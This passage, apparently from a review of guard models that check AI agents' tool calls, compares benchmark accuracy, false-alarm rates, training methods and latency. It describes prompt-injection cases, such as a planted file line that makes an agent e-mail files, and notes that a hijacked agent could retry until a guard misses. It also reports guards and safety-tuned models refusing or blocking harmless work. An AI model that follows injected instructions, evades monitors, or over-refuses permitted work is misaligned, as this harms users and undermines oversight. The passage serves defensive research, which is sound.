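After training, each model handled 8 to 10 more of the 32 cases safely, a gain of 25 to 31 points. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 16 or 17 points, but the gain was similar in all four models and is unlikely to be chance. The same training added more, 38 to 44 points, on scenarios derived from ToolEmu. The best of the trained agents still acted unsafely in 9 cases. Every case carried a risk, so an agent could also have scored well by hesitating over any terminal command.

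Safiron's test on hand-edited plans is less realistic than it looks. Huang and colleagues built two small systems modelled on MetaGPT and AutoGen, frameworks for making several agents work together. In one system, a planner passes its work to a solver and then to a reviewer. In the other, expert agents advise a "mission director" that makes the decisions. Harm could enter through any of these roles, and the director might give extra weight to a harmful suggestion from an expert.

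The hand edits made this test different from Safiron's training, but AuraGen still generated the harmless plans, and Safiron still judged whole plans before anything ran. With the adapter that standardizes log formats, Safiron's accuracy on this test was over 90%, somewhat below its score on Pre-Exec Bench.

Without the adapter, Safiron did worse on every measure, so part of a guard's drop in performance in a new setting comes from difficulty reading the log. That part may be fairly easy to fix, because an adapter that Huang and colleagues trained without two of the usual log styles still converted those styles well.

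### Other groups' test sets

A harder test uses records that another group collected and labelled by its own rules. Zheng and colleagues ran five specialized guards on five test sets. One guard, ShieldAgent-THU, comes from another group and judges whole trajectories. One test set, ASSE-Security, contains 762 annotated records of agents facing security threats. They left out the AgentHarm calls labelled controversial in TS-Bench.

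| Model | Trained to judge | ATBench (current) | R-Judge | ASSE-Security | AgentDojo calls | AgentHarm calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 57.0% | 70.0% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 72.1% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | Trajectories | 61.9% | 88.7% | 71.7% | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| StepGuard | Both | 71.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 56.4% | 62.2% | 62.9% | 83.0% | 73.1% |
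| ShieldAgent-THU | Trajectories | 64.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 65.2% | 56.4% |
| TS-Guard | Single calls | 56.6% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Safiron | Plans | 63.2% | 53.5% | 52.6% | 76.8% | 53.8% |

AgentDoG and StepGuard started from the untrained Qwen3-4B, and ShieldAgent-THU and TS-Guard from Qwen2.5-7B. Safiron's starting model, Ministral 8B, is not in the comparison.

Safiron's judgement hardly carries over to single calls. Mou and colleagues tested it on all 731 AgentHarm calls, and it did worse than giving every call the same label, whether controversial calls were counted as unsafe or safe. When they were counted as unsafe, Safiron's accuracy was 46.1%, while flagging every call would have scored 71.8%. When they were counted as safe, its accuracy was 64.0%, while passing every call would have scored 71.3%. Safiron was trained on plans that contain no tool outputs, but the input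 in these tests included a history full of them. The scores show that a company shouldn't use Safiron to check calls, though they don't measure how well it checks plans.

TS-Guard transfers well as long as the task stays the same. It classified 91.7% of the AgentDojo calls correctly without any AgentDojo data in training. The environment, user tasks and tools were all new, but it was still classifying one call at a time, and the same group had labelled the training and test calls.

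On finished trajectories, TS-Guard scored about 16 points above its starting model on both R-Judge and ASSE-Security, but on ATBench it scored 56.6%, almost the same as the starting model's 56.4%. Its F1 of 21.8% on ATBench implies that it caught only about 12% of the unsafe trajectories and raised almost no false alarms.

The position of the unsafe step may explain this. TS-Guard learned to rate the current call in light of the history. R-Judge's records are shorter than ATBench's, so an unsafe action in them tends to be nearer the end. ATBench's trajectories average nine turns, and if the agent leaks a file at turn four and then writes a summary, the last action looks harmless. Another possible explanation is that TS-Guard's training covered only malicious requests and prompt injections, whereas ATBench includes accidents. Running TS-Guard on every step of the ATBench trajectories would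 help to separate the two explanations. If it missed unsafe steps only because they came early, it would then flag them.

StepGuard's results are the most even of the five, probably because half of its training examples were single calls and half were whole trajectories. But it gained only 1.7 points over its starting model on the AgentHarm calls, which is within the noise. Zheng and colleagues read the 268 unsafe cases that StepGuard missed across the five test sets. The causes were split almost evenly among malicious intent, the effects of particular tools, authorization and privacy, harm that builds up over several steps, and prompt injection. None accounted for more than a fifth of the misses, so adding one kind of training example is unlikely to remove most of them.

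TS-Bench is also limited because Mou and colleagues collected its calls from agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. A much stronger agent might make subtler mistakes or give better reasons for unsafe calls, and a guard's score on these older records wouldn't show whether it could catch them.

### Why does AgentDoG do worse than its starting model?

AgentDoG, a guard model fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B on more than 100,000 synthetic trajectories, averaged 74.1% accuracy on finished trajectories, against 70.5% for Qwen3-4B. On single tool calls, it averaged 52.5%, against 79.3% for Qwen3-4B. The training apparently made the model about 27 points worse at this closely related task.

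The next table splits this result into hits and false alarms. Its figures are approximations calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, and the numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

| Test | Unsafe cases flagged, Qwen3-4B → AgentDoG | Safe cases flagged, Qwen3-4B → AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, finished records | 76% → 96% | 37% → 20% |
| ATBench, finished trajectories | 21% → 85% | 7% → 60% |
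| AgentDojo, single calls | 62% → 100% | 3% → 65% |
| AgentHarm, single calls | 53% → 96% | 9% → 95% |

AgentDoG improved in both respects only on R-Judge. On the other test sets, it caught more harm mainly because it flagged more cases overall, including safe ones. It flagged nearly every AgentHarm call, so its verdicts there barely distinguish safe calls from unsafe ones.

The input format is a likely cause. AgentDoG was trained on complete trajectories, which show the outcome, while the single-call tests stop before it. ShieldAgent-THU shows the same pattern. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B, it gained on all three sets of complete trajectories but lost 17 to 18 points on both sets of single calls. TS-Guard, which was trained from the same model on single calls, gained on both.

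But format can't be the whole explanation, because AgentDoG also lost 13 points on ASSE-Security, which consists of finished records. Judging from its scores there, it missed about a dozen more unsafe records than Qwen3-4B and raised about 85 more false alarms. This loss is hard to see in the 74.1% average because the large gain on R-Judge offsets it.

The two tasks also define "unsafe" differently. In AgentDoG, one unsafe step makes the whole trajectory unsafe, while in TS-Bench the label applies only to the current call. Suppose the agent in the folder example e-mails the files to the stranger and then moves notes.txt into a subfolder. The second call is safe under TS-Bench's rule, but under AgentDoG's rule a guard would be right to flag the trajectory at that point. This difference could explain some of the false alarms on AgentDojo.

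This explains much less on AgentHarm, which has no prompt injections. Zheng and colleagues also excluded calls labelled "controversial", which covered most of the harmless-looking calls that serve a malicious request. The remaining safe calls probably come mostly from AgentHarm's harmless tasks, where there is nothing harmful earlier on to flag. AgentDoG still flagged about 95% of those safe calls.

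A shortcut would fit this result better. The pipeline in *AgentDoG* produces no uneventful runs, so the guard could have learned to call a record safe only if the agent defends itself against a threat. It would then flag ordinary tasks that contain no threat. This explanation fits R-Judge less well, since AgentDoG passed about 80% of the safe records there. A tester could take harmless records that AgentDoG flags and add a sentence in which the agent says it has checked for threats. If AgentDoG then stopped flagging them, it would have been relying on such statements.

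The prompts may matter as much as any of this. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B their own prompt for single calls, in which they told it to write four to seven sentences of analysis before the verdict and not to treat sensitive tools as automatically unsafe. AgentDoG used its official prompt and output format, in which the answer is one word. The comparison is therefore between two whole set-ups that differ in prompt and output format as well as training.

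Results for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B show how large such an effect can be. On the same 1,220 AgentDojo calls it scored:

- 44.0% when Mou and colleagues asked for one of three ratings and counted the middle one as unsafe
- 74.7% when they counted the middle rating as safe
- 83.0% with the two-way prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote

The model's parameters were identical in all three cases, but its scores span 39 points, more than the 33 points AgentDoG lost on these calls. Strong models are also affected, though less. GPT-5.4 scored 73.7% on the current ATBench in the benchmark's own paper and 65.9% in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

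Differences between benchmark versions partly explain AgentDoG's weaker results on the current ATBench. Its diagnostic variant was also less accurate there at naming the source of a risk, at 46.8%, down from 82.0%. These differences don't affect the comparison with Qwen3-4B, because both models were evaluated on the same tests.

Training on trajectories probably improved AgentDoG's judgement of short finished records, which would explain its strong results on R-Judge, but also made it more likely to label unfamiliar records "unsafe". It is unknown how much of the loss on single calls comes from the prompt. Running Qwen3-4B with AgentDoG's prompt, and AgentDoG with the single-call prompt, would measure this in an afternoon. Until then, developers should not assume that a guard for finished trajectories can also approve calls before they run.

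### A test with human-checked labels

Zheng and colleagues also assembled a small test from a dataset of agent runs published by the chip company Nvidia. After training had finished, they chose 100 complete runs and read each one to label what the agent had done. Fifty runs were unsafe, and 25 of the 50 safe runs contained an attack that did not lead to an unsafe action. StepGen had no part in producing these runs, so StepGuard could not benefit from patterns specific to StepGen's data.

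| Guard | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 57% |
| TS-Guard | 17 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 56% |
| StepGuard, SFT only | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67% |
| StepGuard, finished version | 44 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 82% |

AgentDoG and TS-Guard did little better than chance, and they failed in opposite ways. TS-Guard was built for single calls, which may explain its poor result. But AgentDoG was built for exactly this kind of input, so its result is further evidence that format is not its only problem.

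The finished StepGuard's 82% accuracy is the best evidence here that a guard trained on synthetic data can judge independent records. But the test had only 100 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and the people who chose and labelled the runs also built StepGuard. With SFT alone, the guard flagged half of the safe runs, much like AgentDoG, which also had only SFT. Reinforcement learning halved those false alarms without reducing the number of unsafe runs caught. StepGuard's variant of GRPO, which puts more weight on whichever class the guard is getting wrong, scored 82% against 75% for ordinary GRPO, but a difference of seven runs could be chance.

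### Harm from what an agent leaves undone

All of these tests check whether an agent did something it should not have done. Suppose the agent in the folder example creates a public link to move a large file, completes the task and never removes the link. Each call served the user's request, but the file is still open to anyone who finds the link. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a missing step an unfulfilled obligation.

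When an agent fails to act, a guard that judges each proposed call has no call to judge. AgentDoG's definition doesn't help much either, because it too requires an unsafe step. The training data do cover inaction to some extent. *AgentDoG* lists failing to act when necessary as a failure mode, and "procedural deviation or inaction" is the most common failure mode in StepGen's pool, with 1,010 of 10,815 records. But StepGen must attach each failure to one unsafe action, such as declaring the job finished too early, which is an awkward way to represent several things the agent never did.

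Feng and colleagues looked for such omissions using SusVibes, a test set that checks separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. They considered only runs in which the code worked.

| Agent's model | Runs that failed the security tests | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

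In one run, the agent added a "Remember me" option to Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. The functional tests passed and the agent stopped. It had not added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so a login cookie still worked after it should have expired.

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, classified which failures were omissions, and the boundary isn't always clear. A reviewer could also describe the Rdiffweb case as writing insecure code, which is an action rather than an omission. The exact split depends on such choices. The table also concerns coding, where a missing check is a common mistake, and the proportions may be quite different for agents that handle e-mail or payments.

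Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench to test guards on this problem, using real runs of coding agents with four recent models. Existing tests such as TraceSafe, which covers risks in multi-step trajectories, focus on forbidden actions. ObligationBench has 120 runs with a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations, and 120 runs with none. GPT-5.6-Sol generated the initial labels, and two experienced software engineers independently checked and corrected them. The engineers agreed on the complete list of obligations in 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences.

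A model must list every obligation left open at the end of a run. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall of 14 existing models, finding 166 of the 339 obligations (49.0%). The highest rate of complete and correct lists was 10.0%. This presumably covers only the 120 runs with obligations, since a model that always answered "none" would otherwise score 50%. Models did worse when a run had several obligations and when an obligation arose early, perhaps because the agent's later work made it harder to notice.

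Synthetic data helped here too. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 10,000 scenario templates, each specifying a task and the obligations the agent would leave open. Language models turned these into 40,000 training examples, which Feng and colleagues used to train ObligationGuard with supervised fine-tuning. On the real runs, it found 195 of the 339 obligations (57.5%) and produced a complete and correct list 21.7% of the time.

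Some of what ObligationGuard learned from invented runs therefore carried over to real ones, and it did better than much larger models. However, GPT-5.6-Sol both planned the training scenarios and drafted the benchmark's labels, so the guard may have scored higher because it learned that model's criteria for what counts as an obligation. The engineers' corrections limit this. The objection applies less to a more practical test, in which the 8-billion-parameter version of ObligationGuard assisted a coding agent. The share of tasks that the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

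## How much harmless work does a trained guard model block?

A guard model can score well on a benchmark and still raise far more false alarms than true ones in ordinary use. The AgentDojo part of TS-Bench has 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones. Mou and colleagues report that TS-Guard, their guard for single calls, reached 91.72% accuracy and 89.49% recall on them. The number of false alarms follows from these figures:

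1. A recall of 89.49% means that TS-Guard caught 315 of the 352 unsafe calls.
2. An accuracy of 91.72% means that 1,119 of its 1,220 verdicts were correct. Subtracting the 315 leaves 804 safe calls that it passed.
3. It therefore flagged the other 64 safe calls, a false-positive rate of 64/868, or 7.4%.

In this test, 83% of the flags were correct, because 29% of the calls were unsafe. If only one call in 1,000 were unsafe, then among 100,000 calls, TS-Guard would flag about 89 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 7,400 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 1.2% of its flags would be correct.

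If the guard wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 20 calls has about a 21% chance of finishing without a false alarm, since (1 − 0.074)²⁰ ≈ 0.21.

### How far these estimates could be off

Both estimates assume that TS-Guard's error rates stay the same outside the benchmark. Many safe calls in the AgentDojo set follow a prompt injection, which makes them harder to judge than calls in ordinary office work. The false-positive rate in real use could therefore be lower, though unfamiliar tools could raise it.

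The share of unsafe calls matters even more. *StepShield* (2026) describes a language model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, not far from TS-Guard's figures. In its test set, 8.1% of cases are unsafe, and about 60% of the judge's alarms are correct. If one case in 1,000 were unsafe, less than 2% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

Published tests rarely show this effect. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' records. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They also tested their own detector on finished sessions. It ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise 12 false alerts for every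 true one. At that attack rate, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending only on how many harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

The independence assumption is also too simple. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal signals, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls. Independent flags would have affected about 69% of episodes, but the probe flagged only 59% because several flags often fell in the same episode. If TS-Guard's errors cluster too, more than 22% of the 20-call tasks would finish undisturbed, but the others would be interrupted repeatedly.

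People stop reading frequent warnings, so sending every flag to a person would not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. When Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline still suggests that human review would work poorly with any guard that produces 80 false alarms per real one.

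### Why guards stop harmless calls

Many guards flag the next call as unsafe if there is an injection anywhere in the history. When Mou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a guard on the AgentDojo calls, it caught all 352 unsafe calls but flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones (62%). ShieldAgent-THU, a fine-tuned guard, caught 97% of the unsafe calls and flagged 54% of the safe ones.

Suppose the agent in the folder example reads the planted line, ignores it and moves notes.txt into a subfolder. A guard with this tendency blocks the move. Because the planted line stays in the history, the guard will probably block the next few calls too, which is one way false alarms can cluster.

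Part of the over-blocking depends on how the operator treats calls rated "controversial", which the figures above count as flagged. If only "unsafe" ratings count, GPT-4o's false-positive rate falls from 62% to 21%, and it still catches 99% of the unsafe calls. TS-Guard's false-positive rate falls from 7.4% to 0.8%, or 7 of 868 safe calls, but its recall drops to 53%. If one call in 1,000 were unsafe, TS-Guard would then raise about 53 true alarms and 800 false ones per 100,000 calls. An operator could block the "unsafe" calls immediately and send the "controversial" ones to a slower, more careful check.

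Guards also flag work that is poorly done but harmless. Zheng and colleagues found that in 64 of its 307 false alarms, StepGuard had flagged an inefficient plan, irrelevant material or a similar fault as a safety risk. Most of the others involved sensitive tools or suspicious material that the agent had handled safely.

Harmless instructions from outside sources cause further errors. A file in the shared folder might say that invoices belong in a subfolder called Finance, and an agent that ignores this will do the job badly. Older benchmarks contain few such instructions, so a defence can score well on them by rejecting every instruction in a tool's output. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 60 tasks for *AgentDyn* that each depend on at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

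In one test of fine-tuned filters that search tool outputs for injections, an unguarded GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks when there was no attack. With a filter called PIGuard it completed 10%, and with ProtectAI's detector it completed none. PromptGuard 2 did not lower utility without attacks, but under attack it cut utility from 56% to 21%, because it discarded a tool's whole output whenever it found an injection, including information the agent needed. These filters check the text that tools return, not the agent's calls, so they can't detect whether the agent would have ignored the injection.

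A guard can be right to block a call in a harmless task, because the agent may have tried something the user never authorized. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two defences on 1,242 harmless episodes each and checked the blocked calls against a list of authorized calls for each task. Tool-Guard blocked a call in 32 episodes (2.6%), and none of those calls was authorized. Policy-Guard blocked at least one call in 307 episodes (24.7%), and 322 of its 374 blocked calls were authorized.

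Policy-Guard later approved 175 of those 322 false positives in the same episode, after a step such as asking the user for confirmation. It never approved the other 147, which were spread over 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed. A false-positive rate does not distinguish a short delay from a failed task, so it needs to be read together with utility.

### Stopping the task or explaining the problem

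The simplest response to a flagged tool call is to end the task, but a system can instead block the call and let the agent try something else. Mou and colleagues built TS-Flow, which returns TS-Guard's analysis and ratings to the agent so that it can choose a new action. They compared it with LlamaFirewall, which ends the task, using TS-Guard as the guard in both. The table gives results on AgentDojo tasks under attack.

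| Response to a flag | GPT-4o agent, attack success | GPT-4o agent, utility | Qwen2.5-14B agent, attack success | Qwen2.5-14B agent, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| End the task | 0.95% | 20.79% | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Return the guard's reasons (TS-Flow) | 1.16% | 42.78% | 1.79% | 42.72% |

Ending the task and using TS-Flow both stopped nearly all attacks. Ending the task lowered utility by about 6 points for each agent, while TS-Flow raised GPT-4o's utility by almost 16 points. The comparison slightly favors TS-Flow, because LlamaFirewall also used PromptGuard 2, whose false alarms could end a task too.

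Utility can be higher with a guard than without one because the attack itself lowers utility. Once GPT-4o follows the planted instruction, it may spend its remaining steps on the attacker's goal. In the folder example, TS-Guard blocks the e-mail and its feedback identifies notes.txt as the source of the request, so the agent goes back to sorting files. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-4o averaged 6.4 steps per task without a guard and 3.8 with TS-Flow.

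Part of the gain may come from how tasks are scored. If Mou and colleagues kept AgentDojo's rule that a task with harmful side effects counts as a failure, preventing the theft turns some failures into successes even when the agent's other work is unchanged.

Attacks succeeded against the Qwen agent only 18% of the time, so it had much less to regain, and its utility hardly changed. Current agents resist simple injections far better than GPT-4o did, so a guard is unlikely to raise their utility by 16 points.

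A guard's feedback helps an agent only if the guard is usually right. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with ShieldAgent-THU in TS-Flow, the Qwen agent's utility fell from 42.6% to 26.4%. An agent can work around an occasional false alarm, but if the guard flags most of the steps a task requires, the agent may have no acceptable way to finish it.

The content of the guard's feedback also affects how much work the agent completes. On ASB's indirect injections, the Qwen agent had an attack success rate of 86.5% and a utility of 52.3% without a guard. Returning only TS-Guard's safety rating to the agent lowered attack success to 26.0% and left utility almost unchanged at 52.5%. Returning the full output lowered attack success to 7.0% and raised utility to 58.1%. An agent that sees only the rating knows that something is wrong with the call, but it may not realize that it is following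 an attacker's instructions and may try the same thing another way.

Repeated attempts are the main danger of letting the agent continue. TS-Guard misses about 10.5% of unsafe AgentDojo calls. If a hijacked agent made three attempts and the misses were independent, at least one attempt would get through 28% of the time. TS-Flow's attack success rate was only slightly higher than LlamaFirewall's, so most agents in this test apparently did not keep trying. An attacker who knew about the guard could instruct the agent to keep trying.

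### Balance-GRPO: correcting the guard during training

Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce over-blocking by changing how StepGuard learns. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Ordinary GRPO rewards correct answers without regard to this difference. Balance-GRPO, their variant, gives more weight to whichever class the guard currently judges less accurately. It works as follows:

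1. The guard writes eight answers to each of 64 inputs. An answer earns 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if the risk type is also right. A wrong verdict earns nothing.
2. Each answer gets an advantage *A*, computed as in ordinary GRPO.
3. The training program computes the guard's accuracy on the safe and unsafe inputs in the batch. The gap Δ is safe accuracy minus unsafe accuracy, measured relative to a target that the developer sets. Gaps of less than 2 points count as zero.
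4. Answers about safe inputs get the weight ω = 1 + 2·max(−Δ, 0), and answers about unsafe inputs get ω = 1 + 2·max(Δ, 0). Only the class with the lower accuracy, relative to the target, gets a weight above 1.
5. A second factor, *c*, raises the weight of a class that has fewer examples in the batch. The new advantage is *A*′ = *c*·ω·*A*, with the combined weight kept between 0.75 and 1.5.

For a batch with the guard's accuracies after SFT, equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs, and a target of zero, Δ is −0.218 and the weight for safe inputs is 1.44. If six of eight answers correctly call a harmless e-mail safe and earn the same reward, the weight raises their advantage from +0.58 to about +0.83 and lowers that of the two false alarms from −1.73 to about −2.49. Training then penalizes these false alarms more heavily than equally common misses. The extra weight disappears as the gap closes.

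The weight has no effect when all eight answers are the same false alarm, because their advantages are then zero. Balance-GRPO therefore corrects errors only when the guard's answers to the same case vary. If the guard always flags a certain payment tool, for example, correcting it requires better examples or an SFT stage that leaves some variety in the answers.

The table compares the training methods on the fixed test sets.

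| Training | Accuracy on safe cases | Accuracy on unsafe cases | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 21.8 points | 79.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 13.0 points | 81.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO with fixed class weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 points | 81.8% |
| SFT, then Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 8.0 points | 82.2% |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, Balance-GRPO cut the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 21.6%, but the share of unsafe cases missed rose from 11.7% to 13.6%. Much of the change therefore came from making the guard more permissive, though overall accuracy also rose slightly. Fixed weights narrowed the gap between the two error rates equally well but made the guard too permissive, so it missed 22.5% of unsafe cases.

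The difference was larger in a running agent. On AgentDojo, the agent's utility was 90.7% with the Balance-GRPO guard and 85.3% with the ordinary GRPO guard. On AgentDyn, it was 66.7% and 60.0%, a difference of four of 60 tasks. Attack success was only 0.3 percentage points higher with Balance-GRPO on each benchmark. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

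Equal accuracy on safe and unsafe calls is also a questionable goal for ordinary work. If one call in 1,000 is unsafe, a 15% error rate on both types means 15 missed attacks and almost 15,000 false alarms per 100,000 calls. A developer could set the target gap well above zero, so that training aims for higher accuracy on safe calls. The right value depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a blocked safe call.

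### StepGuard in a running agent

Zheng and colleagues tested several guards with the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When a guard flagged a call, the call did not run and the agent received a message to reconsider. Unlike TS-Flow, this set-up did not give the agent the guard's reasons.

| Guard | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, utility | AgentDyn, attack success | AgentDyn, utility | AgentHarm, harmless tasks completed |
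|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 18.7% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

StepGuard lowered the average attack success rate across AgentDojo and AgentDyn from 23.2% to 5.3%, a relative reduction of 77.3%. Average utility fell from 81.5% to 78.7%.

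The utility figures apparently come from tasks without attacks. Zheng and colleagues list a score of 55.0% on AgentDyn for Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injections, the same score that Li and colleagues measured for it without attacks. If the utility figures do exclude attacks, the agent completed about four fewer of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with StepGuard than without it, and no fewer of AgentDojo's 97.

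That result is better than expected from the per-call error rates. AgentDojo tasks took about four guarded calls each with StepGuard. At a false-positive rate of 7.4%, TS-Guard would interrupt about a quarter of harmless tasks of that length, yet the agent it guarded completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks than the unguarded one. Either TS-Guard raises fewer false alarms when the history contains no injection, or the agent usually recovers after a block. The number of harmless calls each guard blocked in these runs would show which explanation is right, but Zheng and colleagues do not report it.

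Guard models block much more harmless work on AgentHarm, whose harmless tasks mirror its malicious ones and so are especially easy to mistake for misuse. StepGuard cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 70.9% to 52.8%, a loss of about a quarter, and ShieldAgent-THU cut it by about three-quarters. A company whose agents handle security testing or fraud investigations should expect losses closer to those on AgentHarm than to the 2.8-point average, which excludes that benchmark.

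Some guards block much more harmless work than others. In *CT0* (2026), which describes models for cybersecurity, an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 attack-free AgentDojo tasks. It completed 13 with one guard and 22 with another. The guard that blocked less harmless work also stopped more attacks, letting 2 of 64 succeed, compared with 4 for the other guard and 16 with no guard.

### False alarms on real work

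Benchmarks can only suggest how often a guard would interrupt real users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a more direct measurement. Its guard judges Claude Code's riskier actions before they run. The guard is a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a detailed prompt and no fine-tuning for this job. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

The guard works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. The second rechecks only the flagged calls, using written reasoning, and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4%. At that rate, a harmless task with 20 calls would finish without a false alarm about 92% of the time if errors were independent.

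The second stage also let some dangerous calls through. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. If one call in 1,000 were unsafe, these rates would still produce almost five false alarms for every true one.

Anthropic keeps those false alarms tolerable by letting the agent continue. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides what happens next. This limit also guards against repeated attempts. At the payroll company Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions include a block, though that figure does not separate false alarms from correct blocks.

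The 0.4% rate shows that a guard can raise few enough false alarms for daily use in coding. The published tests of TS-Guard and StepGuard don't show whether a fine-tuned model with 4 or 7 billion parameters can match that rate, because they use benchmarks instead of a company's ordinary traffic.

### Delay and computing cost

A guard that checks every call makes the agent wait each time. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.60 seconds per check for StepGuard, 0.90 for ShieldAgent-THU and 0.92 for TS-Guard on AgentDojo. Tasks averaged 4.2 calls, so StepGuard added about 825 generated tokens and 2.5 seconds per task, which was 7% of the total task time. At 0.60 seconds per check, a coding task with 200 checked calls would take about two minutes longer.

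Larger checking systems are slower. Mou and colleagues measured 8.75 seconds per check for AGrail, which uses GPT-4o to build and apply a safety checklist, and 1.36 seconds for TS-Guard in the same test.

Returning reasons to the agent also gives it more text to read. TS-Flow increased the average input length by 36% for the GPT-4o agent and 89% for the Qwen agent. The agents took fewer steps under attack, which partly offset the added reading. Harmless tasks contain no attack that would lead the agent into extra steps, so this offset would probably disappear.

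*AgentDoG 1.5* avoids repeated delays by checking the whole trajectory once, just before the agent's final reply. The 4-billion-parameter guard produces its first token in less than 0.3 seconds on average, but it writes its analysis before the verdict. The published token counts and speeds imply a wait of about 8 to 10 seconds per reply. A check this late can stop an agent from revealing a password in its reply, but it can't prevent earlier actions, such as moving stolen files out of a folder. The paper reports only the unsafe replies that got through, not the harmless replies that the guard blocked.

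A guard can still check calls before they run, but with less compute, if it reasons only about doubtful cases. Claude Code lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project run without a check, and Anthropic's first stage then clears most other calls with a single token. If a fine-tuned guard wrote 200 tokens for only the 8.5% of calls that its first stage flagged, it would generate about 18 tokens per call on average instead of 200. The saving shrinks if the first stage flags too many calls, so a guard that over-blocks also uses more compute.

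## Does safety fine-tuning make an agent less capable?

Safety fine-tuning can make an agent less capable, but the measured loss ranges from about one percentage point to nearly all of the agent's ability to finish a task. The range is wide partly because papers often combine three kinds of loss. An agent may refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). It may accept a task but use its tools less well, for example by writing malformed calls. It may also get worse at general skills such as mathematics or coding.

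Few studies look at more than one or two of these. Xie and colleagues, who built ToolSafety, measured over-refusal and tool use. Zhou and colleagues measured only whether AutoSafe's agents completed their tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injection and separated refusals from malformed calls. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested tool use after training on AgentAlign's data. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics and science, but not tool use.

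### Refusals and malformed calls

Li and Zhao ran small models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and recorded each model's first step, before it had read any tool output. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are three methods of training models to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Valid first call | Refusal | Malformed output | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
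| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |

StruQ mostly broke the format of the model's tool calls, but the model usually recovered on a later attempt. SecAlign mostly made the model refuse. Mistral 7B did not recover after SecAlign training and finished one of 97 tasks, compared with 49 before. A developer would need to repair the format errors by teaching the call format and the refusals by adding harmless requests.

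The last column probably overstates what these agents can do. For every model, the share of tasks finished and the share that ran out of steps add up to 100%. "Finished" therefore seems to include any task that the agent declared complete, even if it did the work incorrectly.

Meta SecAlign shows that training against injection doesn't have to do this much damage. It has a separate message role for untrusted input, and its completion rate was only 1 point below that of the undefended model. The comparison is not exact because the undefended model was the older Llama 3.

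### ToolSafety's small average loss

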